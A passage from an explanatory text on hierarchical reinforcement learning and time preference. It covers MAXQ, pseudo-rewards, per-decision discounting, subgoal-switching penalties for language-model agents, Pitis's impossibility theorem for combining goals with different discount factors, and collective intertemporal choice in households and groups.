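| Completing the whole task after Get | Seven moves, the putdown and the 20 for delivery | 12 | 6.53 |
| Total | | 10 | 4.58 |

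The first three terms add up to −2, which is the value of Get by itself, so an agent that considered only this subtask would have no reason to collect anyone. The agent has a reason because completing Get makes the delivery possible, which is worth 12 one level up. With discounting, the delivery is worth 7.24 when it begins, and the agent multiplies this by 0.95^2 because Get takes two steps.

Completion values also help the agent learn from delayed rewards. An agent without a hierarchy has to pass information about the reward of 20 back along every square of the route. In MAXQ, once the agent has a rough estimate of the value of delivery, it can directly credit the decision to do Get. When Get ends after N steps, the agent moves its completion estimate part of the way towards γ^N times the value of the state it reaches. Klissarov and colleagues count this kind of shortcut among the main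 benefits of hierarchical learning.

Discounting makes the values harder to store. Dietterich points out in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that Get always ends with the taxi at the passenger's location. Without discounting, its completion value is the same wherever the taxi started, so the agent can store one number for all starting squares. With discounting, the value depends on how long Get takes. At γ = 0.95, the delivery in the example is worth 6.53 if Get takes two steps and 5.32 if it takes six.

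By leaving out irrelevant information, MAXQ can represent the undiscounted taxi task with 632 values, while an agent without a hierarchy needs 3,000. If MAXQ keeps that information, it needs 14,000 values, and in Dietterich's experiments this version learned more slowly than the agent without a hierarchy.

### When the best way to reach a subgoal hurts the larger goal

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and then reach a goal in the next one, using as few steps as possible. The near door is 2 steps away and leaves 10 more steps to the goal. The far door is 4 steps away and leaves only 5. If the subgoal is just to leave the room, the robot takes the near door and needs 12 steps in total, instead of 9 through the far door. The far door adds 2 steps inside the room and saves 5 outside it, but only the steps inside the room count toward the subgoal.

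Dietterich describes a similar maze, in which the upper door leads to a square 2 steps from the goal and the lower door to a square 6 steps away. From part of the first room, the lower door is nearer, so the robot leaves through it and takes a longer route overall.

He calls a policy recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best available, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. Taking the near door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

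The hierarchy may also rule out the best policy. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot whose fixed skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual movement. According to Dietterich, an agent that can choose single actions as well as options can still learn the best policy, but the extra choices may slow its learning.

Dietterich nevertheless aims for recursive optimality, because it lets the agent solve a subtask without knowing what comes next. The taxi can learn Navigate once and use it to reach both the passenger and the destination. A subtask adapted to one larger goal would be harder to reuse.

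How much the agent loses depends on whether the subtask can end in different ways. The taxi's Navigate subtask can end only at one specified place, so no ending is better or worse than another. Leaving the room can end in two ways, with different consequences. Building the forester's road can end in many ways, and the cheapest passable road may be too weak for loaded timber trucks.

### Pseudo-rewards

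A designer can correct a subtask by adding a pseudo-reward that depends on the state in which the subtask ends. The agent uses it to learn the subtask's policy but does not count it towards the real value of the task. With a pseudo-reward of −10 at the near door and −5 at the far door, the robot scores the two routes at −12 and −9 and takes the far door. In Dietterich's maze, the correct pseudo-rewards, −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one, make the recursively optimal policy hierarchically optimal too.

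The correct pseudo-rewards are the values of continuing from each door, so a designer who knows them has already solved part of the larger task. A poor guess can create a new error. Suppose the designer sets the near door's pseudo-reward at −30 instead of −10. A robot that starts 1 step from the near door and 7 from the far one will score the routes at −31 and −12 and walk to the far door, even though the near route takes 11 steps in total and the far route takes 12.

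The agent can also improve the guesses itself. Dietterich describes a 1995 method by Dean and Lin in which the agent solves the subtasks, works out what each ending is worth, and uses the results as new pseudo-rewards. Repeating this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it may take as long as solving the whole problem without a hierarchy.

In his experiments, Dietterich gave acceptable endings a pseudo-reward of 0 and all other endings a fixed penalty, such as −100. This worked well on the problems he tested, but it cannot make the robot prefer one acceptable door to another. For that, he suggests giving the robot a few versions of the subtask with different pseudo-rewards and letting it learn which works best.

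A badly chosen ending condition for a subtask can even stop the agent from ever finishing. Suppose the robot can also move west, back into the first room, and the designer ends the second room's subtask when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room. It then leaves that room to complete the subtask there, and goes back and forth forever. Dietterich fixes this by counting the second room's subtask as successful only if the robot reaches the goal. He adds that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

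He also tested a remedy that doesn't require better pseudo-rewards. Once the agent has learned the values, it compares all available actions at every step instead of running each subtask to its end. This can improve on the policies it learned for the subtasks. But the agent has to learn completion values for every state at every level, including states where it would otherwise never make a high-level choice, which takes more exploration, computation and memory.

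### Discounting per decision instead of per step

Applying the discount factor γ once per decision at an upper level, rather than once per time step, can reverse the agent's choice. An upper level makes fewer decisions than the levels below it, so each one can span many steps. Suppose γ is 0.95 per step, and the agent can pursue a subgoal that brings a reward of 8 after 5 steps or one that brings 10 after 20 steps. Discounted at every step, the rewards are worth about 6.2 and 3.6, so the agent chooses the first subgoal. If γ is applied only once to each reward, they are worth 7.6 and 9.5, and the agent chooses the second.

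| Reward | Discounted per step | Discounted per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 after 5 steps | 8 × 0.95^5 = 6.2 | 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 |
| 10 after 20 steps | 10 × 0.95^20 = 3.6 | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 |

Per-decision discounting also makes the agent's choice depend on how the designer divides the task, even when the route, the reward and the waiting time stay the same. If the 20-step route consists of five subgoals, its reward is worth 10 × 0.95^5 = 7.7, which is still more than the alternative's 7.6. With six subgoals, it is worth 7.4, so the agent chooses the alternative.

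In *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026) describe an agent that chooses a subgoal and a budget for it in problems such as planning a route with limited travel. The agent discounts rewards within a subgoal at each step, but it discounts everything after the subgoal by a fixed factor per decision, however many steps the subgoal takes. Wang and colleagues chose this approximation to simplify the search for a plan and make training more stable.

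They also prove a limit on the error it causes. Let γ be the discount factor per step, N the duration of a subgoal and μ its average duration. The designer picks a reference duration m and sets the discount factor per decision to γ^m. If the value of the next state is never larger in size than V_max, the error in valuing a subgoal is at most

V_max × |ln γ| × √(Var(N) + (μ − m)^2),

where Var(N) is the variance of the duration. The error comes from using γ^m where the correct factor is γ^N. Each step of difference between N and m changes the factor by at most |ln γ|, and the square root is an upper limit on the average difference.

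The shortcut is therefore safest when all subgoals take about the same time. With γ = 0.95, V_max = 10 and m = 5, the error is at most 0.5 for a subgoal that takes 5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 1. For the two subgoals in the table, the designer might set m to 12.5 steps, halfway between their durations. The error could be as large as 3.8. The discount factor per decision would be 0.53, which makes the rewards worth 4.2 and 5.3, still in the wrong order. No choice of m can correct the order, because 10 remains larger than 8 when both are multiplied by the same discount factor.

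The error is smaller when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 0.999, the same two durations give an error of at most 0.08. This bound applies to a single decision, with the value of the next state taken as given, so errors can accumulate over a longer plan.

Wang and colleagues' agent still performed well. In one route-planning setting with 500 locations, it earned an average of 31.6 over ten training runs, compared with 13.0 for the closest earlier method. These results do not show how much the shortcut hurt or helped. The main ablation, which added parts of the system one at a time, varied the subgoals, the budgets and the planning model, but not the discounting.

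### Agreement between levels and a model of drug seeking

An upper level can safely discount per decision if its discount factor matches the time its decisions take. Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, set discount factors this way for a simulated agent with three levels. Each option consists of two shorter ones at the level below. If the top level uses a factor of 0.9, the middle level uses √0.9 (about 0.949) and the bottom level uses the fourth root of 0.9 (about 0.974). Four steps at the bottom then reduce a value by the same 10% as one decision at the top. The three levels therefore share a single time preference, unlike goals that have different discount rates.

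In a test with food rewards worth 10 each, the agent at every level valued the earlier reward at 9 and the later one at 8.1. When Palod and colleagues instead used the same discount factor for all levels, the agent valued the food less at lower levels, although neither the food nor the delay had changed.

The model is meant to explain why people with an addiction may seek a drug they say they value little. The agent learns from prediction errors, the differences between the values it expects and what its latest experience suggests. Normally it stops adjusting a value when the average error is zero. In the brain, the chemical dopamine carries this learning signal. Following earlier models, Palod and colleagues represent the drug's effect on dopamine by adding a fixed amount D to the error whenever the agent acts to get the drug.

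Each level in the model learns from the value at the level above, so the added amount, D, builds up. Suppose D is 3 and the drug option's value at the top level is 5. Ignoring discounting and any reward on the current step, the error at the middle level is zero only when its value reaches 8. The bottom level learns from that value and settles at 11. Food has no added amount, so its value is the same at all three levels.

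The drug's values therefore settle in this model, but too high. In Redish's earlier 2004 model, the error never settles, so the agent keeps raising the drug's value. In Palod and colleagues' hierarchy, the upper level, which stands for deliberate thought, can assign the drug a moderate value while the lower levels, which stand for habits, greatly overvalue it.

Palod and colleagues then gave the agent a choice between a food reward of 15 and a drug reward of 15 followed by a punishment of 10. They put one level at a time in control. The agent chose the drug more often when a lower level was in control, and lowering γ from 1 to 0.8 and then 0.6 increased drug seeking at every level. This is partly because their equation discounts future rewards but not D, so D makes up a larger share of the total when discounting is steep. When they delayed the food by one step and offered the drug immediately,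 the lower levels preferred the drug at every γ tested.

This fits a 2017 meta-analysis by Amlung and colleagues, which linked steeper discounting to heavier drug use and more severe problems. This link does not show which causes which, and Palod and colleagues suggest that drug use may make discounting steeper. Their evidence comes only from simulations, which they have not compared directly with the choices of people with an addiction. The model also requires each level to know how many steps away a reward is, so it can remove the discount from the level above and apply its own. Palod and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be biologically realistic.

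### When to keep a subgoal and when to replace it

A taxi using MAXQ normally continues with a subtask until it reaches one of the endings its designer specified. Some language-model agents instead decide at every turn whether to keep their current subgoal or write a new one. An agent that replaces its subgoal every turn hardly has a hierarchy, since no subgoal lasts long enough to guide several actions, but one that never replaces it may keep pursuing a subgoal that is finished or no longer useful.

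Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, studied both problems in HiPER, an existing system. It estimates the value of choosing a new subgoal and the value of continuing with the old one, and uses the difference to train the decision between them. It correctly discounts for duration by multiplying the value that follows a subgoal of D turns by γ^D. But the comparison doesn't directly account for how long the current subgoal has lasted. During training, the share of turns on which HiPER replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn rose to more than half.

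The researchers added two small penalties to the signal that trains the agent to decide whether to keep or replace a subgoal. One applies when the agent replaces a subgoal after a single turn, and the other when it keeps a subgoal that has already lasted eight turns or more. The researchers did not change the task's rewards or the signals that train the agent to write subgoals and choose actions.

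The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, using Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters. An agent might have to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere, within 50 turns. They trained each version three times with different random seeds and evaluated it on 128 held-out episodes every five updates. The table gives the average over the three runs, using each run's best evaluation for success.

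| Penalties | Turns on which the agent replaced a subgoal too soon | Turns on which it kept one too long | Average length of a subgoal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HiPER) | 0.553 | 0.147 | 1.7 turns | 83.3% |
| For replacing too soon | 0.085 | 0.185 | 4.7 turns | 89.2% |
| For keeping too long | 0.565 | 0.045 | 1.6 turns | 84.1% |
| Both | 0.073 | 0.098 | 4.0 turns | 91.4% |

The penalties clearly changed how long the agent kept its subgoals. This alone does not show that the agent planned better, because the researchers measured premature and overlong subgoals with the same limits they used to train it. Task success is a more independent measure, but the evidence that the penalties improved it is weaker.

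With three runs per version, the gain of 8.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 16.0 and a p-value of 0.046. At the end of training, success rose from 81.5% to 89.3%, a gain with an interval from −0.3 to 15.9 and a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Three runs are too few to show that using both penalties gives more success than penalising early replacement alone.

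The researchers tried several penalty strengths and chose the one with the highest success rate on the same ALFWorld evaluations, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too large. The strongest penalty reduced both kinds of mistake the most, but success fell back to 87.5%, so the agent sometimes does better by breaking the limits.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues did not readjust the penalty strength for their other tests, so those results are free of this selection effect. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, best-evaluation success rose from 61.4% to 69.3%. With a small Llama model from Meta, success on ALFWorld rose from 28.6% to 52.1%. These results also come from three runs each, but they make it less likely that the ALFWorld gain was due only to chance or tuning.

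Much of the gain with Qwen came from tasks that involve moving two objects, where success rose from 23.1% to 81.1%. In these tasks, the agent must keep one subgoal until it has placed the first object, then switch to a second subgoal. The HiPER runs varied widely on these tasks, with a standard deviation of 31 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A simpler change might work as well. The researchers switched off HiPER's own penalties for keeping a subgoal in these comparisons. They did not test a plain ban on replacing a subgoal after one turn, or vary the limits of two and eight turns. In successful ALFWorld episodes, the average number of subgoals ranged from 3.5 for the simplest kind of task to 8.4 for moving two objects. Over 50 turns, that allows about 14 turns per subgoal for the simplest tasks and 6 for moving two objects, so a fixed limit of eight is unlikely to suit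 both.

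## Combining goals that have different discount rates

Levels of a goal hierarchy can use different discount factors and still share one time preference, because their steps differ in length. Separate final goals may not share a time preference. For example, a forester may care far less about income in thirty years than about income now, but care almost as much about woodpeckers nesting then as now. If the forester discounts each goal exponentially, pursuing either one alone would not lead them to change plans just because time has passed, but pursuing the sum of the two can.

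### The Procrastinator's Peril

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example called the "Procrastinator's Peril". Every day, an agent chooses between work and play. A day of play brings a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work brings a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding up the discounted rewards from play and work.

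| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work is worth 0.3. Discounted to today, tomorrow's play is worth only 0.25, while tomorrow's work is worth 0.27.

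The next day, the agent recalculates. Play is now immediate, so it is worth 0.5 and work is worth 0.3, and the agent plays again, still intending to start work a day later. It does this every day and ends up following the worst plan in the table. The moving-window agent failed in a similar way, always planning to stop at the next step, but here the agent discounts both goals exponentially.

The agent is in the same state every day, so a fixed rule based only on the current state makes it either always work or always play. To play once and then work, it has to remember that it has played. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) describes a similar problem with two people, Alice and Bob, who receive the same rewards but have discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3. The best number of steps to stay in one state before moving to another depends on both discount factors, so an agent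 acting for the pair has to count its steps.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis then asks whether any other way of combining the goals would avoid the problem. He sets four conditions:

- The agent's preferences are coherent under uncertainty. They satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, so the agent ranks plans by their expected value. Each goal's own ranking of plans must satisfy these axioms too.
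- The agent is time-consistent.
- If two plans are equally good for every goal, they are equally good overall. Economists call this Pareto indifference.
- The method works for any set of goals, including conflicting ones with different discount factors, and every goal has some influence on the result.

Pitis proves that no method meets all four conditions if it judges plans by the current state alone, without regard to history.

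The proof starts from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under this theorem, the first and third conditions require the combined value to be a weighted sum, w_1V_1 + w_2V_2, plus a constant. V_1 and V_2 are the values for the two goals, and w_1 and w_2 are fixed weights.

Now suppose the agent compares two plans that begin with the same action. Let D_1 and D_2 be the differences between the plans for the two goals, measured from the next step. The agent can calculate today's overall difference by discounting each goal separately and then adding:

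w_1γ_1D_1 + w_2γ_2D_2.

If it is time-consistent, it must also be able to combine the goals first and then apply a single overall discount factor, γ:

γ(w_1D_1 + w_2D_2).

The two results must agree for every pair of plans. If the plans are equally good for the second goal but not for the first, D_2 is zero, so γ must equal γ_1. If they are equally good for the first goal but not for the second, γ must equal γ_2. Both kinds of pair exist, because the agent can choose between policies at random and adjust the odds until two plans are equally good for one goal. The two discount factors must therefore be equal, but the worker's are 0.5 and 0.9.

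Someone could avoid the conclusion by rejecting one of the conditions, and Pitis mentions that economists and philosophers have disputed both time consistency and part of the first condition. He also asks whether there is an objectively correct time preference that the agent should apply to every goal. Applying one would remove the conflict, but he leaves the question open.

The conflict also disappears if the discount factors differ only because of risk. If play has a low factor only because the agent might lose the chance to play, the agent can include this risk in its forecast and use 0.9 for both goals.

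### Letting the weights change

Pitis's solution is to let each goal's weight depend on what has already happened. After every step, the agent multiplies each weight by that goal's discount factor. If work and play both start with a weight of 1, their weights on the second day are 0.9 and 0.5. Work is then worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and play 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent works, as it had planned.

On the first day, the agent assigned these same values to work and play on the second day, so the rule satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. Moghimi and colleagues use the same update when they combine several discount factors for a single reward.

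The combined reward is no longer Markovian, because the value of a day of play depends on when it comes. If the overall discount factor is 0.9, a day of work always counts for 0.3, while a day of play counts for 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. The agent can calculate this by storing one extra number per goal instead of its whole history, and adding these numbers to the state makes the reward Markovian again.

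The theorem fixes only the ratio between the goals' weights, so the agent could set the overall discount factor to the highest of the goals' discount factors, or rescale the weights to add up to 1 at every step. Pitis regards the choice of method as an unanswered question about values, and warns against accepting one just because it seems to work.

With each step, the ratio of work's weight to play's grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. It grows about 19-fold over five steps and about 357-fold over ten. As long as the other goals' rewards stay bounded, the goal with the highest discount factor eventually determines nearly every choice, however small its initial weight was.

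### How much the first day should decide

The solution makes the agent carry out the first day's preferences forever. Pitis raises this objection himself, citing a 1978 result by John Ferejohn and Talbot Page that, under time consistency and some mild conditions, the first period's preferences override those of all later periods. This may be harmless for someone who wants to finish a report, but it is harder to defend if preferences change or if later periods belong to later generations.

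Giving every generation's preferences a positive weight doesn't solve the problem. If there are infinitely many generations and the benefits are bounded, the weights must add up to a finite total, so a finite group of early generations holds nearly all the weight.

Another option is to ignore the starting date and choose the fixed rule with the best long-run average. In the example, the agent would then work every day, which is worth 3.00. This approach misses an improvement, because playing on the first day would raise that day's value to 3.20 and leave every later day's value at 3.00.

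Pitis proposes two compromises. The simpler one resets the weights every N steps. With N = 31, the agent plays once, works for 30 days, then repeats. The first cycle alone is worth 3.09, more than working forever.

The other, which he calls historical discounting, gradually reduces the influence of earlier preferences. At each step, the agent updates a goal's weight, y_i, as follows:

new y_i = η × y_i × γ_i/γ + (1 − η) × w_i.

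Here w_i is the weight the goal would have if the agent started afresh, and η is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 1, the agent follows the first day's preferences forever, and at η = 0 it starts afresh at every step.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and both goals start with a weight of 1. Work's weight then stays at 1. If η is 0.95, play's weight falls to 0.58 on the second day, which is low enough for the agent to start work, and eventually settles at 0.11. If η is 0.5, play's weight never falls below 0.69, so the agent still plays forever. The agent starts work only if η is above 0.6, and starts on the second day only if η is above 0.9.

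Pitis also tests a case in which the agent's preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually shifts from liking ordinary play to liking occasional play, which brings 0.5 only after a long enough break and has a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows some of his results, with value judged by the first day's preferences.

| η | Best course of action | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
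| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then once every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then once every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the compromise lowers value by only 0.002 under the first day's preferences, which give very little weight to rewards more than 50 steps away. The later preferences prevail only after a long delay. By step 10 the agent would like an occasional day of play, but it waits about 40 more steps for one. A lower η would shorten this wait but further reduce value under the first day's preferences. Pitis gives no rule for choosing η, and an agent that uses this method is only approximately time-consistent.

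### Households and other groups

People who share a budget face the same difficulty when some are more patient than others. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, a draft of an article they published in 2015, describe a household of two. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience one of 0.8, and they choose whatever gives them the highest total value. They can each have 10 units of benefit now or 15 in the next period:

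- 10 now is worth 10 + 10 = 20
- 15 in the next period is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5.

They take the 10. If both options are delayed by one period, the 10 is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the 15 is worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they wait.

Alone, Constantine would choose the 10 in both cases, and Patience would choose the 15. But Constantine's weights shrink faster with delay, so Patience's preferences count for more in choices about later periods. The household's discount factor from one period to the next rises from 0.65 to 0.68 to 0.72, and approaches 0.8. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of this kind is present-biased if the members share a utility function and at least two with different discount factors have positive weights. If a large population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum is exactly hyperbolic, as in Sozou's averaging over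 hazards.

A curve fitted to a population's average choices can look present-biased even if every person discounts exponentially. Jackson and Yariv suggest that one person's present bias might likewise come from several motives with different discount factors.

### Why an average discount factor fails

The household could instead discount at a constant rate between its members' rates. Jackson and Yariv show that it would then sometimes reject a plan that all its members prefer. Suppose one member has a discount factor of 0, another has 1, and the group uses the average, 0.5. The table shows the value of three plans, each lasting three periods.

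| Plan | Value at γ = 0 | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Both members prefer B to A, the first because it gives more immediately and the second because it gives more in total. But the group chooses A, because at γ = 0.5 the loss in the middle period outweighs both gains.

Jackson and Yariv's main theorem generalises this example. They define time consistency by conditions taken from Koopmans, including stationarity. If a group's utility function meets these conditions, varies smoothly and never contradicts a unanimous preference, it must use the discount factor of one member. If all the members have different discount factors, it must match that member's preferences exactly.

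Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third person with a discount factor of 0.5 joins the group. Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B and two prefer A to C, so each option loses a majority vote to another. The person with the middle discount factor doesn't decide the outcome, because the most patient and least patient members can outvote them together.

### Choosing for other people in the laboratory

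In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people choose for others whose discount rates differ. Sixty participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, acted as "social planners". In each of 38 choices, a planner decided how much money three other roles would receive. Jackson and Yariv assigned discount factors to the roles and used those factors to calculate the payments.

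In one pair of choices, two of the roles had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 whatever the planner chose.

| Timing | Earlier reward of 105 | Later reward of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reward immediate | 105, 105, 80 (total 290) | 32, 144, 80 (total 256) |
| Both one period later | 21, 95, 80 (total 196) | 6, 130, 80 (total 216) |

A planner who maximises the total chooses the earlier reward in the first row and the later one in the second, as more than a third of the participants did. Across all such choices, three quarters of the 60 planners were present-biased and only one was consistent. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the others also gave some weight to equality.

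Nobody in the experiment had to wait for money, which let Jackson and Yariv control the discount factors exactly, as they could not have done with real delays. In the main sessions, planners saw only the already discounted payments, so the results show how people balance different members' gains more than how they feel about delay. In additional sessions, coloured tokens represented the periods, and each role had its own exchange rate for each colour. The choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

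### Millner and Heal's reply

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two other properties, stationarity and time invariance. Stationarity concerns only rankings made on a single day. Time invariance means that the group ranks future plans the same way at every date, so only the delay from the present matters.

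Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. An exponential discounter has all three. A β-δ discounter with β below 1 has only time invariance, while an agent with a fixed lifetime is time-consistent but not time-invariant.

A group that gives weight to members with different discount factors cannot have stationary preferences. Its preferences can therefore be time-consistent or time-invariant, but not both. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, relates this to Stéphane Zuber's 2011 theorem. Zuber showed that when each person has a separate stream of consumption, a planner who respects everyone's preferences can be stationary, time-consistent and time-invariant only if everyone discounts exponentially at the same rate.

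Millner and Heal prove that a group using a weighted sum is time-consistent if each member's weight is multiplied every period by that member's own discount factor. This is Pitis's update rule applied to people. If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, their weights one period later are 0.38 and 0.62, rescaled to sum to 1. Waiting for the 15 is then worth 10.27 and taking the 10 is worth 10, so the household waits, as it had planned.

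Millner and Heal show that the shift, which may look unfair to Constantine, is equivalent to keeping the members' weights fixed and counting everything they have received since the start. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday, and a planner divides it equally between them. Ada spends her share quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner ignores the past and divides the remaining money equally again, which takes some of Bertha's savings. A time-consistent planner lets each twin keep what she has left. Millner and Heal expect most people to find the time-consistent planner fairer.

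Millner and Heal think time invariance is more realistic when different people decide at different times. In their example, a country finds a large oil deposit and each generation decides how much to extract. The people alive at the time are likely to weigh their own views about the future, without adjusting for the views of people who have died. Millner and Heal offer this only as a description of how such decisions happen. A planner who added up the lifetime benefits of every generation would still be time-consistent.

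They also criticise the laboratory test because the planners compared immediate and delayed rewards but never returned to an earlier decision. The planners' choices therefore show a failure of stationarity, not of time consistency. A proper test would let planners choose a plan, pay out the first period's rewards, and then let the planners choose again.

Data from real households are more favourable to time consistency. According to Millner and Heal, a 2014 study by Adams and colleagues strongly rejected a model in which household members share one discount factor and keep fixed weights. A model with different discount factors and changing weights fitted many households' spending. In that model the weights change exactly as time consistency requires, although Adams and colleagues took the result as evidence that differences in patience make households time-inconsistent.

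### What remains of the impossibility result

This criticism does not undermine Jackson and Yariv's mathematics. A group cannot adopt one constant discount factor, respect unanimous preferences and give weight to members whose discount factors differ. If it adds up the members' values with the same weights every period, it will sometimes reverse its decisions. But Jackson and Yariv's broader claim, that every such group must be time-inconsistent, depends on requiring the group to judge the future the same way at every date.

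Changing the weights restores time consistency only if the starting date is meaningful. The twins have such a date because they received their equal shares on a particular day. A person who has always wanted both work and play may have no such date, and if they declare every Monday a new start, they can play every Monday. Even a household that agrees on a starting date has to remember it and resist requests to renegotiate, which Constantine has a reason to make after the first period.

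Sometimes a group can avoid the conflict by dividing what it owns. Pakhnin compares a meadow, which villagers can split into private plots, with a fishing ground, where the fish move around and the village has to agree on a single catch. Two foresters could likewise divide a stand of trees and each cut their half when they liked, but they could not divide the flood risk downstream.

### When the most patient person prevails

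Even when members can consume separately, small differences in patience can make their consumption extremely unequal in the long run. Suppose a planner divides income between two people with discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95 a year, and each person's benefit rises with the logarithm of consumption. If the planner weights them equally at the start, the best plan gives them equal amounts in the first year. After 100 years, the more patient person gets 2.8 times as much as the other, and after 500 years about 188 times as much.

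Pakhnin traces this problem to Ramsey's 1928 paper, which conjectured that the most patient people would end up owning all the capital while everyone else lived at subsistence level. In 1982, Truman Bewley studied an economy in which people can borrow freely against their future income. Less patient people consume more early on and repay their debts later, so their consumption eventually falls towards zero. In Robert Becker's 1980 model, people cannot borrow. The most patient person still ends up with all the capital, but the others can live on their wages.

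These models describe people who live forever, or families that act as if they do. Falling consumption within one lifetime may be what an impatient person chose, but over several generations it impoverishes descendants who never agreed to the borrowing. A planner could protect them by resetting the weights each generation, but would then have to take savings from patient families, as the time-invariant planner took them from Bertha.

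### Learning several horizons for one reward

An agent can also use several discount factors when it has only one goal. It learns a separate value for each factor, all from the same stream of rewards. These values are predictions over different horizons, so the agent does not need to balance the interests of several goals or people.

In 2019, Fedus and colleagues used fixed weights to combine values learned with different discount factors, which can make an agent time-inconsistent. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* instead has the agent learn the weights, which can differ between states. The aim is to avoid choosing a discount factor by hand for each task.

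Its experiments first measure how much the best horizon depends on the task. An agent with a single discount factor collected 40 rewards from two clusters on a grid. It did best with an effective horizon of about 16 steps when the clusters were compact, and 32 when the rewards were more scattered. Longer horizons also worked better when there were fewer rewards.

The adaptive agent learns values for ten discount factors, with effective horizons from 2 steps to infinity. A small network weights and combines these values. The agent trains this network to make the combined value predict the total undiscounted reward well, so the ten discount factors all help estimate one objective.

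The researchers tested the agent on three tasks in succession, for 4,000 episodes each, with a maximum total reward of about 40 in each task. In the first, the agent collected scattered rewards. In the second, it had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The third offered eight small rewards worth 4 in total and a jackpot of 36 that disappeared after a time limit. For an agent with one discount factor, the best horizons were 16 to 32 steps in the first task, 32 to 512 in the second and about 128 in the third.

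The adaptive agent scored between 36 and 40 in all ten runs, close to the best agents with a single discount factor. In the third task it always learned to collect the jackpot but collected the small rewards less reliably. The network gave most weight to a suitable discount factor in only four runs of this task, and to worse ones in at least five. The agent still reached the jackpot in those runs, including some where an ordinary agent using the most heavily weighted discount factor failed, so its success did not come only from finding the best discount factor.

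The researchers also helped the agent adapt by restarting its exploration at each change of task and giving it a learning rate they had tuned for the new task. They have not yet compared the agent with other methods that adjust the discount factor automatically, or tested it on problems too large for a table of values.

The idea draws partly on neuroscience. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* cites two studies from 2025, by Masset and colleagues and by Sousa and colleagues, as evidence that different dopamine neurons represent value over different timescales. Paul Masset also co-wrote the reinforcement learning paper.

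Several timescales would give a brain information that a single discount factor loses. Suppose one neuron's signal corresponds to a discount factor of 0.5 and another's to 0.9. For a reward of 1 that is five steps away, the signals are 0.03 and 0.59. The 0.59 signal alone could mean a small reward soon or a larger one later, but the ratio between the two signals gives the delay, and the delay and either signal give the size of the reward. Finding neurons with different timescales does not show how the brain combines their signals when it makes a choice, or whether combining them causes present bias.

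## Weighting outcomes by distance and spatial scale

Discount factors, however an agent combines them, weight outcomes only by when they happen. The forester therefore still has no way to weight the valley flood by distance, though it would come soon after felling and harm people some distance away. Levin's cognitive light cone does not provide a weight for distance either.

### Travel, influence and concern

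A distant outcome can be worth less to an agent because it takes time and effort to reach. Food an hour's walk away comes an hour later and leaves the walker tired. Distance can also weaken the agent's influence, as when smoke from a fire thins out before it reaches the next town. The agent may also know less about distant effects. A forester, for example, may have little idea what a flood would destroy downstream. Finally, the agent may simply care less about what happens far away.

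Suppose the forester now learns all the facts, so ignorance is no longer a reason to give the valley less weight. Travel costs and weak influence still belong in the forecast. The forester subtracts the travel costs, or counts the smaller effect that reaches the valley. Reducing the result again would count the same fact twice, as with fire risk. Only a lack of concern for the valley still needs its own weight, just as pure time preference does after the agent has allowed for risk and growing wealth.

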